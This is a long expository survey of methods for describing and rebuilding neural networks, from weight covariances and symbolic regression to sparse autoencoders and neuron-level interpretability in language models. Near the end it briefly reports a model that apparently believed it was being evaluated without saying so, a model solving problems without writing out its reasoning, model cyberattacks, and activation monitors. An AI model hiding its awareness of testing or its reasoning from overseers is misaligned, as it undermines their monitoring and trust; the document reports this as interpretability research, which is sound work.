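Gromov's formula for modular addition gives working weights without any training, so people can already build one small network from a description. For networks that handle photographs or measurements, researchers have tried four kinds of description: statistics of the weights alone, a record of which input features matter most, hand-written weights for a circuit, and formulas or programs that replace parts of the network.

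### Drawing new weights at random

A layer with 500 neurons and 100 inputs has 500 lists of 100 weights. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tested what happens if we throw the lists away and keep only their covariance,

C = (1/d) WᵀW,

where W is the table of weights, with one row per neuron, and d is the number of neurons. C records how strongly the neurons, taken together, respond to each direction in the layer's input. To make a new layer, we fill a table G with independent Gaussian random numbers and use the weights GC^(1/2). The new neurons differ from the old ones, but as a group they respond to the same directions in roughly the same proportions. Guth and colleagues call the result a rainbow network.

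From the second layer on, there is a complication. The new first layer passes on much the same information as the old one, but in different coordinates. Suppose the old layer produced the activations (a, b) and the next layer relied on a. If the new layer produces (−b, a), the next layer has to rely on the second number instead of the first. Guth and colleagues therefore align each layer before they sample the next one:

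1. They run training images through the trained network and through the part of the new network that they have built so far.
2. They find the rotation A that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones, measured by average squared distance.
3. They replace the next layer's covariance C with AᵀCA and draw that layer's weights from it.

They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, networks sampled in this way all approach the same function as their layers get wider.

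Guth and colleagues' main test used a network with seven hidden layers that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy. At the largest width they tried, the sampled network reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. Most comparable methods with fixed features stay below 83%, though they cite one that reaches 90%. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the sampled network gives the same answer as the original. The 92% and 85% networks could agree on anywhere from 77% to 93% of images.

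The sampled network also reuses more of the trained network than its covariances. The alignment step uses the trained network's activations as its target, and the 85% version reuses the trained final layer. The architecture also has fixed filters, called wavelets, that detect edges and textures. Training only determines how to combine their outputs, so the description doesn't need to include how to compare neighbouring pixels.

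The covariances were fairly simple. In a smaller network with layers 128 neurons wide, about 30 directions were enough to preserve accuracy. Guth and colleagues could also approximate the important directions from the previous layer's activations, without using the labels, although this worked less well in deeper layers.

Tracking the weights during training showed that the neurons mostly stretched along the important directions and otherwise kept their random starting positions. In these networks, individual neurons hold little of what training added. This isn't true in general. Narrower networks fit the model worse, and on ImageNet the model failed at the widths people use in practice. Some neurons in ImageNet networks specialise in recognisable things, and a single Gaussian distribution can't describe a mixture of specialised neurons.

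### Finding the features from gradients

A rainbow network needs the matrix WᵀW from a trained network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a way to estimate it, up to scale, without looking at the weights. They use the average gradient outer product,

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each input, and the sum runs over the n training examples. If f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and there is a third input that f ignores, the gradient is (3, 1, 0) everywhere, so

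M = [[9, 3, 0], [3, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0]].

The ignored input's entries in M are all zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that WᵀW is proportional to M at every layer of a trained fully connected network, where M is computed from gradients with respect to that layer's inputs. The correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97 in the first layer of networks trained on four face-classification tasks. Its median across 121 tabular datasets was above 0.85.

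M can reveal things about a network that its accuracy doesn't. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 91% accuracy, but M showed that it relied mainly on the eyes. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points when the researchers gave everyone in the test photographs the same lips, but by 27 points when they gave everyone the same eyes.

They then used M to add feature learning to kernel regression, which normally lacks it. Their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, works as follows:

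1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that every input counts equally.
2. Fit f by kernel regression, with exp(−γ‖x − z‖) as the similarity between x and z, where γ is a positive constant and ‖x − z‖² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. Calculate the average gradient outer product of f, use it as the new M, and go back to step 2.

Each round makes distances depend more on the inputs that affect the answer. On 12 face-classification tasks, the main direction in the final M correlated above 0.99 with the main direction in a neural network's first layer. On the 121 tabular datasets, the algorithm averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel with M fixed and 79.4% for neural networks.

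This is a weaker test of rebuilding than it appears, because the algorithm receives the training data and labels but never sees the network. Its success supports a general rule about which features networks learn, but nobody has described a particular network and rebuilt it from that description. The algorithm also reproduces only the first layer's features and uses the kernel for the rest. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a later extension, *Deep RFM*, which repeats the procedure layer by layer, with untrained random features in between.

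Later work has tested the rule on problems whose solutions are better understood. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, ran recursive feature machines on arithmetic mod 61. The machines fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for several rounds before rising sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, M gradually developed blocks whose entries were constant along each diagonal, so for addition each entry depended only on the difference between two numbers. Kernels with random blocks of this form learned the task easily. Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that the machines use the same Fourier method as neural networks, although the machines have no neurons and don't use gradient descent.

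The rule itself was an educated guess. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative for networks trained with weight decay of strength λ. If training has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this generally matched the weights better than M did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which M is almost uncorrelated with the weights.

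The choice of rule made little difference to accuracy. Recursive feature machines averaged 85.2% on tabular data with the exact rule and 85.1% with M. On modular addition, the two versions learned different feature matrices from the same data, but both got every test sum right.

Theorists can now follow the whole procedure for a linear version. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the targets depend on only a few directions. With unlimited data, the first update finds those directions exactly, and later updates only change their relative weights. With n examples in d dimensions, the error in the feature matrix is at most proportional to √(d/n) in every round, so quadrupling the data halves this limit. Errors don't build up across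 rounds, even though each round reuses the same examples.

Besides prediction, the method can help people monitor or steer a model. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does this by treating the main directions of M as representations of concepts.

### Writing a circuit by hand

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Cammarata and colleagues studied the weights leading to these neurons and worked out how the network builds curve detectors from simple edges and lines. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they used the main ideas of this account to construct their own curve detectors. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training.

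When shown synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded in approximately the same way as the natural ones. This is much better evidence of understanding than a rainbow network's accuracy, because every weight came from an explanation that a person can read. The explanation also covers the mechanism, since the artificial network goes through the same kind of intermediate steps as the natural one.

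But a match on synthetic curves doesn't determine how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial neurons in place of its own. The natural neurons may respond to things other than clean curves, and later layers may use those responses. Measuring classification accuracy after the swap would test this, ideally alongside accuracy with the curve neurons deleted. If deleting them barely lowered accuracy, good accuracy after the swap would be weak evidence that the artificial neurons can replace them.

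An account of single neurons can also miss features that several neurons represent together. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some of the neurons that had made no sense on their own help represent interpretable features. A more complete reconstruction would have to include these shared features as well as the curve detectors.

### Replacing parts with formulas

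Finding a description by hand is slow, so other researchers have a computer search for one. Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to parts of a network. The software records a chosen part's inputs and outputs, and a genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines formulas to fit them. The result is a list of formulas with different trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. The user picks one to replace the original part, and the rest of the network can continue training.

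The method worked well on small physical systems. Tan and colleagues trained networks to predict how particles move under four different forces, including springs and electric charges, and recovered the correct law for each force. They also trained networks on only ten data points each, with the governing equations of heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator built into the loss, and extracted the exact solutions from them.

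A formula can also make better predictions than the network it came from. In another experiment, a network learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations, from a single trajectory. The network predicted that trajectory better than the formulas extracted from the network did, but the formulas had much smaller errors on 200 new trajectories. A physicist would welcome this, but the formulas are not a faithful reconstruction of the network, because they leave out the mistakes it had learned.

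The search becomes infeasible when there are many inputs. A formula with ten operations, each of them +, −, × or ÷, has 11 places for inputs. There are 16,796 ways to arrange the brackets and about a million ways to choose the operations. With two inputs to choose from, that makes about 4 × 10¹³ formulas, and with 100 inputs about 2 × 10³². Many of these formulas are equivalent, and a genetic algorithm doesn't try them all, but even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

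Fitting formulas to a network is also easier when the network keeps its calculations in separate parts. Suppose the answer is a(b(x)), and there are a million candidates for each of a and b. If one part of the network computes b and another computes a, we can fit them separately and consider two million candidates in total. If we can only observe the final output, we have to consider all 10¹² pairs. The particle networks had one part for the force between two particles and another for its effect, and Tan and colleagues found that symbolic regression on the raw data failed to recover the forces. Most networks aren't divided this way. A calculation may be spread over many neurons that also take part in other calculations, leaving no single part to record.

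Tan and colleagues replaced feedforward layers in a language model with formulas. These layers have too many inputs and outputs to search for formulas directly, so they first compressed the inputs and outputs into fewer numbers. In most cases, the compression alone damaged the model's predictions nearly as much as the compression and formulas together.

### Formulas for classifiers

Classifiers need a different method, because many scores can produce the same decision. Suppose a network separates points inside an ellipse from points outside it. It could compute g = x₁² + 2x₂² and compare it with 1, or it could use g³ or some more complicated function of g. Fitting the network's output directly would mean finding a formula for this extra function too. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, avoids this by searching for a formula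 whose gradient has the same direction as the network's at every data point. At the point (1, 1), for example, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and that of g³ is (54, 108), which points the same way.

Wetzel tested the method on six networks with two to six inputs and reports four exact recoveries and two good approximations. One of the approximations gives the same classification as the correct rule. That rule had the form a/s > 1, with s positive, and the search found a − s, which is greater than zero exactly when a/s is greater than 1.

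A seventh experiment shows the difference between explaining the data and explaining the network. In the training data, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were either both above 1 or both below 1, so either product alone was enough to classify every example. Symbolic regression on the data found a rule that used only x₁x₂. The network had learned to use the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and Wetzel's method found this sum. The two rules classify the training data identically but can give different results elsewhere. For instance, if x₁x₂ is 1.5 and x₃x₄ is 0.1, the first product is above 1, but the sum is below 2.

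### Extracting programs

A formula has no memory, so it can't describe a network that reads a sequence step by step. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns such networks into Python programs. Tegmark, a coauthor, has a proposal for provably safe AI that depends on this kind of extraction.

MIPS first trains a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state after each item in a sequence. It then tries to translate the hidden states into whole numbers. If this succeeds, the network can be written as a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as code. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a 1. Its table has eight rows,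 one for each combination of two states and four pairs of digits.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and the language model GPT-4 solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. The comparison is out of date, since language models have become much better at programming. Solving a task is also different from recovering what a network learned, because a program that a language model writes for the task needn't use the network's algorithm.

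Like symbolic regression, MIPS depends on finding a small set of separate variables. A hidden state of 20 independent bits would have more than a million possible values, and the table would need several rows for each. If the network stores information as continuous numbers that don't fall into clear groups, an exact table may not exist.

### What survives in each reconstruction

| Description | Accuracy | Fidelity | Mechanism | Human readability |
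|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight covariances | 85%, or 89% with a retrained classifier, against 92% | Agreement of 77–93% is possible at 85% accuracy | The directions each layer uses, but not its neurons | Low |
| Average gradient outer product | Higher than neural networks on tabular data | Very similar main features in the first layer | First-layer features only | Moderate, since it can show which pixels matter |
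| Hand-written weights | Not determined by tests on synthetic curves | Approximately the same responses to those curves | The steps that build a curve detector | High |
| Formulas | Sometimes higher than the network's | Good in small systems, but can lose the network's mistakes | What each replaced part computes, but not how | High for short formulas |
| Programs | 32 of 62 tasks solved | Potentially exact if the states are discrete | The states and the rules for updating them | High for short programs |

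The most readable descriptions mostly come from tasks whose answers people already knew how to write down, such as spring forces and binary addition. The curve detectors are the main exception, but they are only a small part of InceptionV1. The rainbow network covers every learned layer of an image classifier, but someone who read its covariances would not know how the classifier recognises a cat.

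### From programs to weights

Building a network from a program is much easier than extracting a program from a network. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so programmers can use it to write algorithms that a transformer could carry out. Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Together they come close to the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording wanted, at least for short algorithms that people already understand.

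*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a fixed sequence of elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers, computes a function to within an error ε, then some neural network computes it to within 2ε. The length and complexity of the calculation limit how large the network needs to be. The proof replaces each operation with a small block of neurons and connects the blocks in the same way as the operations.

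Building a network to follow a known algorithm can give a far smaller network than the usual approximation theorems, which only consider how smooth a function is. For a network that computes the shortest routes between all pairs of k points to within an error ε, the usual bound on size grows like 1/ε to a power proportional to k². If the network follows the standard shortest-path algorithm, its size only has to grow like log(1/ε) for a fixed number of points.

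Compiled networks are also useful for testing extraction methods, because researchers know which program each method should recover. But a compiler gives each operation its own place in the network, while training may mix several operations in the same neurons. So a method that recovers every compiled program could still fail on a trained network that computes the same function.

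## How much of a large language model can be described and rebuilt?

Nobody has yet described a whole large language model well enough for someone else to rebuild it from the description. The most obvious obstacle is size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so nobody can check them all, as researchers can for modular addition. A model also has too many parts to study by hand. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, and someone who spent a minute on each would need about two and a half working years. Most researchers therefore describe one part at a time, and some then replace the part with its description to see how much worse the model gets.

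### More features than dimensions

It isn't obvious which parts to divide a large language model into. The AI company Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in these models rarely correspond to one clean feature. A year later, it described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

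The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and has to represent five features. We can give the features five directions in the plane, 72 degrees apart, and read each one by taking the inner product of the activations with its direction. If every active feature has strength 1, the readings are:

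| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one active feature, a ReLU with a threshold just above 0.31 removes every false reading. When two neighbours are active, their readings are both 1.31, which is too high but still identifies the right features. In the last row, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activations as feature 2 at strength 0.62, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

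Features interfere with each other less in higher dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so k other active features change the reading of a feature by about √(k/d). With 1,000 dimensions and ten other active features, that is 0.1. A network can therefore store many more features than dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. The hypothesis usually comes with the assumption that features are directions, and there is good evidence that some are. Simple weighted sums of activations can detect many concepts, and adding a single direction to a model's activations (steering) can change its behaviour in a chosen way. But models represent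 months and the numbers in modular addition on circles, which need two dimensions each. Even when steering along one direction makes a model refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

### Learning a dictionary

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, we can try to work out the directions from the activations alone. This problem is called dictionary learning, and sparse autoencoders are the most common way of attempting it on language models. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector h by Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists how active each feature is. A small encoder network computes z from h, and training minimises

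‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over many activations, with every zᵢ at least zero and every column of D of length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features inactive.

The second term also makes activations too small. If a single feature has true strength a and activation z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. One remedy, called Top-k, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

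*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classic condition under which the code is unique. It uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation vector has two different codes with at most m active features each. If one did, subtracting one code from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m. In the plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark of the five-feature dictionary is 3. This guarantees a unique code with one active feature but not with two, as the last row of the table showed. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard.

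This condition assumes that we already know the dictionary. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, reviews results on recovering the dictionary as well. If the spark condition holds and the codes vary enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related theorem that covers superposition and doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance, but it limits how many features each data point may contain. For sparse autoencoders, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery when the features are extremely sparse. When they are less sparse, some true features come out too weak or disappear.

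It is unclear how much of this applies to real models. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers know little about whether trained dictionaries satisfy the theorems' conditions. The usual encoder also seems too simple to find the codes the theorems describe, because it computes only one weighted sum per feature before applying the nonlinearity.

### Features that occur together

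Real features are rarely independent. Zhao notes that if two of them always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them. Partial overlap also makes features harder to separate, especially when one concept is a special case of another.

Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction p and "dog" by a perpendicular direction q. A dog produces p + q, and any other animal produces p. A dictionary containing p and q describes a dog with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary containing p and (p + q)/√2 describes the dog just as accurately with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the first feature is active for every animal except dogs, an effect researchers call absorption.

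Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a general version. An optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another is, so it cannot contain both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature that turns on only alongside it. This explains why small autoencoders found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while larger ones replaced it with separate features for digits, letters and other characters in base64. The training objective would split this feature even if the language model had a general concept of base64, so the split does not show that the model lacks one. Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary gets wider, it splits the data into finer categories, until in the limit each direction that occurs in the data has its own feature.

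Correlation alone doesn't prevent recovery. Two features can occur together most of the time and remain stable, as long as each covers its full range across the inputs where the other is off. Dorrell also tested real autoencoders against the conditions. They met them on their training data but failed increasingly often on data from more distant sources. A dictionary that suits one collection of text may therefore describe the same model poorly on another.

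### Different seeds, different features

Activations don't fully determine the dictionary an autoencoder learns from them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

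The missing features may matter less than that figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if the angle between them was at most about 46 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none.

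Deleting unstable features had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

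Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so two runs could find the same plane without sharing any directions. A circular concept, such as the months of the year, would behave this way. As predicted, the unstable features of one run spanned much the same region of activation space as those of another. But these regions are large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space's dimension, so some overlap was inevitable.

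Pooling the most stable features from several runs produced dictionaries that were more reproducible and reconstructed the activations about as well. Reproducibility doesn't prove that a feature has a meaning, and neither does a plausible description. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that people have obtained plausible descriptions even for features of transformers with random weights.

### Putting the description back

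A stricter test is to run the language model on the reconstruction instead of the original activations. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. If the loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.05, a tenfold cut in computation raises the loss by 12%. Engineers spend enormous sums to lower the loss by that much.

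An autoencoder also only describes the activations at one point in the model, not how the next layer turns them into new ones. A transcoder models that step by using sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to every later one. The result, which Anthropic calls a replacement model, had the same most likely next token as the original model in about half of cases.

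The replacement model matched only about half of the original's top predictions, even though it used the original's attention layers. To explain a single prompt, the researchers also add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, taking it directly from the original model. The output matches exactly only because of this correction. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that this method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

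Other researchers describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, but they became more informative as the reconstruction improved. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't mention it.

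This is close to rebuilding from a description, but it has two limits. The two copies learn together, so the second could learn to rely on quirks of wording that mean nothing to a human reader. Each text also describes only the model's state at one moment on one input. Someone with a perfect set of these texts would know what the model was representing each time, but would still have to work out the rule that produced those states.

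### Training models that are easier to take apart

Engineers can train a model with fewer connections instead of untangling a finished one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as they could without pushing the loss above a fixed target, replacing each removed part with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

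One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit's first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model has to choose the closing one. These few parts can do the task with everything else held constant, and the model fails without them.

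For this task, people have a short description of both the function and the mechanism. That description covers a tiny share of what the model does. The circuits for harder tasks were larger, and the team explained them only in part. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Levine called for training methods that produce more legible networks, and sparse training is one, but it needs so much computation that nobody will use it to build a leading model. We also can't tell from a sparse model's circuit how an ordinary model does the same task.

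### Were the neurons readable all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the new reading is that both contain a V-shaped outline. The same neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

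Cammarata thinks that most polysemantic neurons start with one function and gain related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

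In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error is only a few percentage points, so most of the increase must come from better tools or a looser definition of "one meaning". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. The step from "diy" to "do it yourself" makes sense once we know the neuron's history, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" wouldn't have predicted the step.

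Prediction is therefore the better test, and Cammarata's colleagues have tried it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A second model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

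In the test closest to rebuilding, Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. That's impressive for a single neuron, but we can't infer from it what would happen if guesses replaced every neuron at once, because errors in early layers would change the inputs to all the later ones.

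Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter for any one token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, for each token and layer, raised the loss by 2.9%. With the same exponent of 0.05, that is like training with about 44% less computation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so an account of how the model handles one token gets longer as models grow.

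Superposition would still matter even if individual neurons were readable. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that all the layers share. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but this total has only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of the vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest have to overlap. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes evidence that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the total at once, which makes the overlap less worrying.

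### Moving features between models

A description would be more useful if it worked for other models too. Chen, Merullo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by fitting a linear map plus a constant from the activations of one language model to those of another. They used the map to transfer sparse autoencoders, steering directions and simple detectors. The transferred steering directions and detectors recovered much of the performance of those made directly for the second model. Starting from a smaller model's autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

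That result is more informative than a high similarity score, because a steering direction succeeds only if it changes the second model's behaviour. However, the transferred autoencoder needed more training, and some kinds of features transferred better than others. The map also has to be learned from both models' activations on the same text. For models with 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions, it contains eight million numbers.

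Transfer should be easier between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models reuse the functions their neurons learned in the original training. By comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning, they could help an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. But this works because the two models share a history. For models trained separately, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, there is better evidence for shared algorithms than for shared representations.

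### Complete accounts or tools that work now

Two mechanistic interpretability teams that used to seek full explanations have recently joined the pragmatic camp. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six others, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measure its progress on them.

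Anthropic's team, which had pursued complete accounts for longer, has now made a similar change. Its old aim was to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, and its new priority is research that can help safety work within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey argues that the need for such research has become more urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also have to explain actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, and often need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

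Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the long-term goal. If a network's own neurons are its natural parts, researchers can skip the autoencoders and study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a scale that people couldn't manage. This is the most optimistic recent case for the ambitious side. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, but the experiments by Tigges and colleagues give it some support.

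Nanda's main objection is that a list of what each neuron does alone would be incomplete. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and the list wouldn't show this. For GPT-2 XL, the list would run to 15 million words at 50 words per neuron. Readers would also need to know which combinations of neurons matter, and the model has 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

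Partial tools avoid this problem because they are meant to do less. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also used neurons to examine methods that are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, although Lindsey says such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

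## Why do trained networks do well on new data from the same source?

Interpretability tools can show what a network represents on a given input, but not why its answers are usually right on inputs it wasn't trained on. Training only lowers the loss on the training data, and a large network has many settings of the weights that fit those data but fail on new data from the same source. Gradient descent usually finds settings that work on both, and theorists don't agree on why.

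### Fitting random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed experimentally that a network's size explains little about how well it does on new data. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, and it did well on new ones. They then trained the same kind of network in the same way on the same photographs with random labels. It fitted those labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images.

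Hornik, Stinchcombe and White had already proved that weights for such a fit exist. Levine notes that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d adjustable numbers to fit any labels on n points with d coordinates each. A weighted sum turns each point into a single number, which puts the points in order. Each of n ReLU neurons switches on just before one of the points, and its outgoing weight sets the output at that point without changing the output at earlier points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so this construction needs 103,072 adjustable numbers, and many practical networks have millions. The experiment showed that ordinary training can also find such fits.

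This rules out explanations based only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, the network trained on random labels gets about 100% right on its training data and 10% on new data, a gap of 90 points. If a theorem's upper limit on this gap depends only on those three factors, the limit must be at least 90 points. It is the same for real labels, because all three factors are the same. A lower limit for real labels has to depend on the data, the particular function that training found, or both, since these differ between the two cases.

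### Short descriptions

A function that fits its training examples well is more likely to fit new examples from the same source if it has a short description. If we pick a function before seeing any data, it's unlikely to fit n random examples much better than it fits new ones. But if we choose among a huge number of functions after seeing the examples, one of them may fit by luck. There are at most 2ᴸ descriptions of L bits, so few functions have short descriptions, and it's unlikely that one of them fits well only by luck.

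Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the standard theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the length of its description in a code that we chose before seeing the data.

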